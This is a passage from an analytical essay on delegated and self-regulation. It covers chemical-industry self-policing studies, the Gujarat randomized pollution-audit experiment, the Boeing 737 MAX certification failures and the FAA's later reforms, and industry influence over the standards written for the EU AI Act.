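The program's results on safety look better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists who studied pollution counted the accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

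This number needs some caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the research, shows that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The program appears to reduce accidents only because the statistical model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without it, almost four times the rate at non-members. The result was only weakly significant, and the program had no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

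Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. Perhaps the program worked only in its early years, when Bhopal was a recent memory, or perhaps the rest of the industry caught up.

If membership did prevent accidents but not pollution, the difference fits the theory of delegation, because the companies' goals were much closer to the public's on accidents than on pollution. According to the slides, a safer plant saves its owner money on liability and insurance. Its workers also want to avoid injury, and managers can improve safety a lot just by paying attention. Cutting emissions, however, usually takes expensive equipment, and it may earn the company nothing if the law doesn't require it.

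### Outside certification

In 2002 the association decided that outside auditors should certify every member, and it made certification compulsory from 2005. Many critics had asked for outside verification. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that an industry representative cited it in replying to critics in 2002.

Independent auditing seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. They had suggested in 2014 that companies might follow safety rules out of self-interest even without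 an auditor. That can't explain the emissions result, because self-interest was weak there. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have all the right procedures and still pollute.

The other possible reason is that auditors are reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of, companies hired their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment they ran in the Indian state of Gujarat to find out what would happen if companies didn't.

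### How auditors worked in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules looked strict, since an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

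Aud prices were suspiciously low. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors could charge so little because they often skipped some of the measurements. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, so auditors profited from a reputation for leniency. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

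The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly small and medium-sized textile plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
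- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of them so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

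### What changed when the factories stopped choosing

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the readings from the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

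The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories they were randomly assigned to than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. They still cheated sometimes, and readings continued to bunch below the limit, though much less than before.

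Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the overall reduction at 28%.

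The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. This matches how the regulator punished factories. It ordered closures or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to cut. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the factories would have had little reason to change anything.

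The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had other evidence that these factories really were that dirty, so they kept the larger figure.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The fixed fee was also nearly twice the usual price, so higher pay may have made auditors more afraid of losing the work. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution jumped then in the new system and stayed flat in the old one. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

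They suspect that the parts need each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements or accept a bribe, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still gain from being known as lenient. If they are right, a government that copied only the cheapest part might see very little benefit. On a tentative estimate, the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

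Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that supported the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor factories can choose them, and each factory pays a fixed fee. The trial lasted two years, so it is unclear whether the reforms will keep working. Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

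### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, many American factories promised to police themselves, under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. Records for factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 show that they were more likely to keep this promise when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. Factories with a history of breaking the rules, which had the most to improve, were less likely to keep it.

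An explicit threat had the opposite effect from close surveillance. Factories threatened with penalties when they made the promise kept it less well than factories that were not threatened. One explanation is that a threat persuades reluctant companies to sign, which then do as little as they can.

This complicates the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, in which an industry body has to become strict enough to keep the government away. A factory that can satisfy the government with a signature needs to do much less. A government that wants companies to do more than sign therefore has to keep inspecting them afterwards, which limits how much money self-regulation can save.

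### From measurable pollution to rare disasters

Pollution is unusually easy to audit. A second inspector can return ten days later, measure the same pipe and find out whether the first one lied. Disasters like Bhopal are too rare to check this way. Suppose each American chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of such a disaster, and Responsible Care halved it. Over the 23,780 plant-years in the accident study, one would expect about 0.24 disasters without the program and 0.12 with it. The data would probably contain none in either case, so the program would look useless despite halving the risk.

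Counting smaller accidents doesn't solve the problem, because BP's injury rate was falling before the Texas City explosion. The evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents is weak, and it comes from accidents small enough for the company to bear much of the cost itself. Those are the cases where its interests are closest to the public's.

Random assignment and central payment should still help with rare disasters, because they remove an auditor's reason to please the client, whatever the auditor is checking. But they may be harder to arrange. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could measure wastewater. Only a few people may understand a new kind of reactor or AI model well enough to audit it, and they may need months to learn how one company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

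Re-checks would work for only part of a safety audit. A second inspector can test whether a relief valve opens, whether operators know the emergency procedure, or whether a safety test gives the result the company reported, but has no such test for a judgment that a plant is safe enough. Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still, because the regulator needs a right answer to compare their reports with. If the regulator used a second auditor's opinion instead, each auditor would earn more by predicting the other's opinion. An auditor who noticed a danger that most people in the field overlooked would then lose money by reporting it.

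The regulator also has to act on what it learns. In Gujarat, the regulator could compare a reading with a legal limit, and the factories that cut their pollution were those so far above the limit that the regulator was likely to shut them down. An honest auditor worried about a rare disaster usually has no such number to report, so the regulator would have to stop a profitable operation based on an expert's judgment. The NRC was unwilling to do that at Davis-Besse.

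## Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft: the 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat depended on the factories for their fees but worked for separate firms. In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that decides whether an aircraft is safe. This seemed to work very well for decades, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an AI regulator modeled on the FAA. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

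### How the FAA delegates certification

An airliner needs two main approvals. A type certificate covers its design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly when it leaves the factory. The FAA delegates work on both.

Congress first allowed aviation regulators to rely on private designees in the 1920s. According to *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), the designees who matter most for new designs are usually engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience who hold key technical jobs at the manufacturer and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer usually nominates and pays them, and the FAA selects, trains and oversees them. The FAA's two main certification branches had about three designees for each of their own staff in 1980 and 11 by 1992. In 1993 GAO, the audit office of Congress, concluded that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95% of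 its regulatory activities.

The FAA uses designees to save money, but also because it needs their knowledge. An internal review in 1989 found that FAA staff had delegated practically all the certification of the 747-400's flight management system because they did not know the system well enough to say how Boeing should test it. A senior FAA official told a conference in 1990 that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". Even GAO, which had called the growth of delegation a significant problem, described designees as indispensable in 2004.

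In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates to companies instead of individuals. A unit inside the company acts for the FAA, and the company both picks and pays the unit's members. Boeing calls its members authorized representatives. Around 2020 it had about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. In the pilots' forum thread *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020), anonymous commenters objected that such comparisons are misleading because many of the 1,500 did routine inspections and paperwork that required little judgment.

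### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer, a sociologist, thinks more money would not free the FAA from this dependence. One of his examples is a fairly simple test in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine. The test should recreate the worst likely collision, so somebody has to decide which part of the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should hit it. The FAA chose 200 knots. Critics pointed out that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA answered that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, but the pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. Engineers who have spent years with such engines can make a good guess, but no rulebook contains the answer, and certifying an aircraft takes a huge number of these judgments.

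According to Downer, the FAA therefore judges the people who build aircraft more than the aircraft. Its staff talk to designees constantly and learn who is careful, who is honest and which designs worry respected engineers. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and later developed the argument in *Trust and technology*.

Letting Boeing's engineers certify its aircraft only works if the FAA knows them and they feel free to voice their doubts. Under the 2005 scheme, the FAA may have gone on trusting engineers it knew less well. One of the forum's commenters wrote that members of Boeing's unit, unlike the older kind of designee, worked largely apart from FAA staff, who did not directly supervise them.

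Relying on insiders also means accepting how they define the problem. Aviation engineers tend to think of a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Downer believes this has made it harder for the FAA to require smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which could save lives in the many crashes that passengers can survive.

### Why delegation looked safe

Flying became extremely safe under this system. Downer cites GAO figures for 1982 to 1991, when investigators identified the cause of 120 major accidents. Failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused only 15 of them, and human error caused 86. But the two causes can be hard to separate. If software pushes an aircraft's nose down and the pilots fail to switch it off in time, an investigator could blame the design or the pilots.

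Several official reviews considered whether designees had a conflict of interest, and largely dismissed the concern. Their main argument was that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does, because crashes reduce their sales. After a series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, for example, airlines cancelled their options to buy the plane and few ordered its successor. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing. Engineers also have personal reasons to be careful. One told Downer that everyone involved knows their own families will fly on these aircraft.

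Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. A manufacturer may stake its survival on a new model, which makes a delay in certification very expensive, and engineers who helped build a system are rarely the most impartial judges of it. In a later paper, Downer adds that engineers manage reliability in ways highly specific to aviation, so accurate predictions about jetliners don't justify the same confidence in predictions about nuclear reactors.

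### What MCAS did and what the FAA learned about it

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. The FAA granted it in March 2017. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS activated when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

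*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the aircraft's development. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation and identified several points at which the FAA could have learned of the danger.

| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result "catastrophic" | Investigators found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about this told the FAA |
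| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed | Investigators found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| 2015–2016 | Representatives raised doubts about MCAS's reliance on one sensor and about whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly | The FAA did not hear of the 2016 concerns from the representative who raised them |
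| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power over the stabilizer at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed to the removal. The officials who approved it did not know about the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which, as it knew, the alert for a disagreement between the two sensors did not work | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

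The 2012 test matters because federal guidelines assume a pilot will respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the investigators accept that not all of these failures to disclose information broke FAA rules. They also could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the 2016 redesign with its request to change the manual.

The FAA delegated to Boeing much of the work that might have exposed the problem. By 2016 Boeing's unit was handling 87% of the MAX's certification, including the flight control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

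### The pressure to avoid simulator training

Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots off their schedules, so the MAX would be easier to sell if pilots of older 737s could fly it without simulator training. Boeing made avoiding this training a directive for the whole program.

This affected the design of the aircraft and the way Boeing described it. According to the notes of the 2013 meeting on MCAS, calling it a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". The same year, an engineer proposed a computer-based speed indicator that pilots could compare with the ordinary measurements, as on Boeing's 787. Managers refused, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have required simulator training. Nearly all airliners newly certified since 1982 had a modern system for displaying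 and ranking warnings. The FAA let Boeing leave it out of the MAX after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and too expensive.

Managers kept a countdown clock for the program's milestones in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" and told investigators that his team also tried to be thorough. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson later testified that when he pointed out that the military would halt production over such problems, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

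### Two crashes in five months

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings, and on the next flight MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The captain later logged several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

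On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

Boeing was not the only one at fault. The Lion Air mechanic gave investigators photographs of a different aircraft as evidence of the repair, and a whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty maintenance. Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS before the first crash, but some people still blamed the pilots.

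### Had Boeing captured the FAA?

The House investigators called it "regulatory capture". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called the report partisan. But Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, ordered a separate staff investigation, which found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests took place while the FAA was deciding whether the grounded MAX could fly again, when one would expect both Boeing and the FAA to be especially careful.

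Much of the evidence about MCAS points to concealment rather than capture. A regulator misled by a company may make a bad decision while still trying to serve the public. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture requires a shift in policy towards the industry's interest, and the better evidence of that is how FAA managers treated their own experts. The House investigators found several cases in which the experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and managers overruled them at Boeing's request. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787, so the problem was not limited to the 737 MAX. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from 2020, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues didn't report them.

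This is decent evidence of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, though managers sometimes overrule experts for good reasons, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer a survey. It is harder to say whether capture caused the crashes. The FAA officials who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual may have been too accommodating, but they also had an outdated idea of what MCAS could do.

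In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process lacked adequate guidance for adding new technology to an old model. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. A timeline by the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) shows that Boeing, the FAA and the auditors were already finding issues with the FAA's delegation to companies while the FAA was certifying the MAX.

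### Was delegation the cause?

The amount of delegation explains little by itself. If GAO's estimate for 1993 is comparable, the FAA was delegating at least as much of its work 25 years earlier, and the safety record in between was excellent.

Defenders of delegation argue that insiders notice problems a government inspector would miss, and Boeing's representatives did. They asked about the single sensor and about repeated activations years before these caused two crashes. An FAA engineer who knew the system less well might never have thought of either. But colleagues at Boeing did not deal with the concerns properly, and the FAA never heard about some of them.

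A survey that Boeing ran in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, helps explain the silence. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Most respondents reported no pressure, and the answers don't prove that anyone changed a technical finding. Still, a regulator that relies on the representatives' candor has a serious problem when more than a quarter of those who responded are afraid to complain.

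Boeing's goals had probably also moved further from the public's. The race with Airbus made delay more expensive for Boeing, while the public's interest in a safe aircraft stayed the same. In the delegation model, this raises b, and the regulator should tighten its limits on what the company may decide. Instead, the FAA handed more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. It may have had little choice, since it had 47 people to oversee all of Boeing.

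Better oversight before certification would not have been enough, though. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA itself decided to let the MAX keep flying, even though it knew that MCAS could force an aircraft down. It grounded the plane only after a second crash and action by other governments. A regulator with more staff, or one that did all its own testing, could have made the same mistake.

So delegation made the FAA dependent on Boeing's honesty when commercial pressure gave Boeing's employees reasons to keep quiet, and the FAA was too weak, and sometimes too accommodating, to find out for itself what they weren't telling it. The easiest of these problems to fix was probably the employees' silence. If the FAA had known in 2016 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and that the system relied on one sensor, its engineers might well have objected.

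### Why Boeing's interest in avoiding a crash was not enough

Boeing had strong reasons to avoid these crashes, and unlike the company in the earlier trillion-dollar example, it could pay for much of the damage. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analyses, which puts the 346 deaths at about $3.5 billion. Forensic Legibility's *Aircraft Type Certification Authority Failure Through Delegated Safety Analysis* puts Boeing's settlement with the Justice Department alone at more than $2.5 billion, and Boeing also lost business while the MAX was grounded for about 20 months.

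This was not enough partly because, as at Davis-Besse, a company acts on the risk it believes in. Suppose two crashes would cost a manufacturer $20 billion, and a safer design with simulator training would cost it $1 billion. If its managers think the crashes have a 1% chance of happening, they will reject the safer design because they expect it to save only $200 million, but if they think the chance is 10%, they will expect it to save $2 billion and approve it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly deal with any MCAS malfunction. It had a test result that suggested otherwise, but the House investigators concluded that even the MAX's chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

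The other reason is that the people who make the decisions don't bear the company's losses. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. He moved to another aircraft program in November 2017, and Leverkuhn left the MAX program in 2018, both before the first crash. These were ordinary career moves, and nothing suggests that either man thought the aircraft was dangerous. But a manager who keeps to the schedule is almost certain to be rewarded soon, and somebody else may bear the penalty for a design flaw years later.

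A regulator can address both problems by making the company justify its assumptions to people who have no stake in the schedule and by protecting employees who disagree. The FAA was already supposed to do both, so the shared interest was never a good reason for it to do less.

### The 2020 reform and the door-plug accident

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but required more FAA oversight of it, protected unit members who raise safety concerns, and limited manufacturers' influence over the people who certify their aircraft. It also gave the FAA a say in who joins a company's unit and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a command from the pilot. Such a rule would have made it illegal for Boeing to keep quiet about the redesign of MCAS.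 The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on how the FAA treats new technology in modified versions of old aircraft.

On January 5, 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair. Nobody died, but the accident exposed sloppy work in Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month.

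*FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) and *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) report that the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, although Claims Journal dates Boeing's loss of this power to the Alaska Airlines accident. The earlier date means that the government, not Boeing, had cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft to fly. Taking back the final check did not prevent the accident, since an inspector of a finished aircraft can easily miss a mistake that workers have already covered with other parts.

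In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported on how manufacturers use their delegated powers. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA agreed with all of them.

### How Boeing got its powers back

The FAA gave Boeing back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft, which the FAA (2025) said would let its inspectors spend more time on the production process. After eight months, the FAA reported that its findings on production quality were comparable to Boeing's. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft again. It had also raised the production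 limit to 42 aircraft a month in 2025 and to 47 by the summer of 2026.

Alternating weeks are a sensible way to test whether a company can check itself, but this test was easier than the one in Gujarat, where a second inspector repeated the same measurement without warning. Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that its powers depended on the result, so its good behavior during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in five years. The FAA (2026) plans to keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production, and a later, unannounced comparison would be more informative. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the aim had been to work with Boeing more collaboratively without softening the rules, but the FAA's managers might have described their approach the same way before 2018.

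The FAA has been more cautious about new designs, the area where MCAS went wrong. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, it said that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots respond to the aircraft (FAA, 2026). It certified the larger MAX 10 in October, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

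These reviews show that the FAA can do more of the technical work than it did for the first MAX. But the MAX 7 took almost a decade to approve, and it was a variant of an aircraft whose flaws several investigations had already exposed. With an entirely new design, the FAA would have no such findings to guide it and would again need Boeing's engineers to tell it where to look.

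## Industry's part in writing Europe's AI standards and code of practice

Boeing's employees checked aircraft against rules that the FAA had written. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further by letting private organisations write much of the rules' detail. For AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC turn the Act's broad requirements into technical standards. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have no such standards yet. Their developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in close contact with the companies.

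### How a private standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a standards body to write each standard, reviews the result and, if it approves, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, any company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks a product breaks the law. A company may instead prove compliance in its own way, but that is harder. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects most companies to use the standards, according to its investigation *Bias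 baked in* (2025).

Most providers of "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses, will also assess their own compliance. Corporate Europe Observatory counts this as a victory for industry lobbyists, but the Commission's original 2021 proposal already allowed it for most of these systems, so later lobbying can't explain it.

The European Commission described its powers over standards in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission can refuse to approve a standard and write its own "common specifications" instead, and seven of its officials observe the drafting. The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard after it is published in the Official Journal. However, if a draft follows the procedure and matches the law, the Commission cannot change its technical content.

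### How "acceptable risk" becomes a technical clause

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". It doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose a program that screens job applications passes 30% of men on to a recruiter but only 21% of equally qualified women. A standard could require that women get through at least 80% as often as men. This program would fail, because its ratio is 70%. To comply, it would have to pass 24% of the women, or 3 more out of every 100. If the limit were 70%, it could stay as it is. Engineers can measure the ratio, but they can't determine by measurement whether the limit should be 70% or 80%.

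The standard could instead prescribe a procedure in which the company sets its own limit, writes down its reasons, tests the program and has a manager approve the result. An auditor can check this too, but the company now makes the value judgement. A company that chose 70% would get the same presumption of conformity as one that chose 95%.

Standards bodies tend to prefer procedures. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC created for AI, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, but it also directs drafters to avoid interpreting the law, and setting any number for acceptable risk would mean interpreting Article 9.

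*Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes a dilemma that some commentators see. The committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to settle such questions by itself, but if it waits for people with opposing interests to agree, they may never do so. The committee also needs more experts. James Davenport, the leader of the working group responsible for the committee's draft on bias, marked the section on measures of bias "help welcomed" in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

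### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for one and got no answer, so it searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who seemed to be working on the committee. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society organisations. American corporations employed nearly a quarter of the company representatives, including four at Microsoft.

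The search found less than three-quarters of the experts, since the Commission put their number at more than 200. The sample may also over-represent consultants, who look for clients on LinkedIn and may be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee there, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias.

The Commission has given two different accounts of how many of the experts come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If consultants count as independent, 62% of Corporate Europe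 Observatory's own sample did not come from companies. But some consultants work for the companies, and consultants don't have to tell the public who pays them.

CEN and CENELEC did not address the count in their statement to the Ombudsman. They listed their efforts to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said that anyone can comment on a finished draft. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else attended or whom those people work for. The Commission says that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, so the Commission had no official record of who employs the experts writing standards for its law.

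A count of members is also a poor guide to who decides, because national delegations cast the votes. Industry is strong in those delegations as well. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British standards body's AI committee, which takes part despite Brexit, were from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions and then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, although the rules require them to present the position their national committee has agreed.

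The small companies' association, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that drafts some of the most important standards, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its members want different things from Microsoft, but they don't represent the job applicant in the example above either. A committee well balanced between large and small companies could therefore still set the limit too low.

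Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy. In April 2026, the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) raised the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists as an important open issue. The Ombudsman's final decision of November 25, 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission reviews the content of the standards meaningfully, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

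The complainant had suggested applying the Commission's rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to reject the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't justify hiding participants' employers.

### What it costs to take part

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. The time required is a greater burden. A trade union representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings while gathering feedback from members is a full-time job, and someone from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sold copies of one draft from €149.80 during the public comment period, which is little compared with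 the salary of someone who can understand it.

The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in standardisation. Each receives an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for all its work on standards, not just AI. The European Commission says this mostly covers their costs, but accepts that long procedures and a lack of expertise still hold them back. They can join the discussions but cannot vote.

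Outsiders may still have made a difference. The European consumer group ANEC helped with the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The civil society members who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory thought they had improved the drafts.

### A fight over an international standard

The clearest case of pressure from large companies concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard edited by a Microsoft employee. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act.

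Part of the problem was that ISO/IEC 42001, in the Commission's reading, treats risk as something that affects the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. In the hiring example, most of the 300 rejected women would never learn why they had failed, so the company might face little risk of a lawsuit. Under a standard based on the company's own risk, the program could count as nearly harmless.

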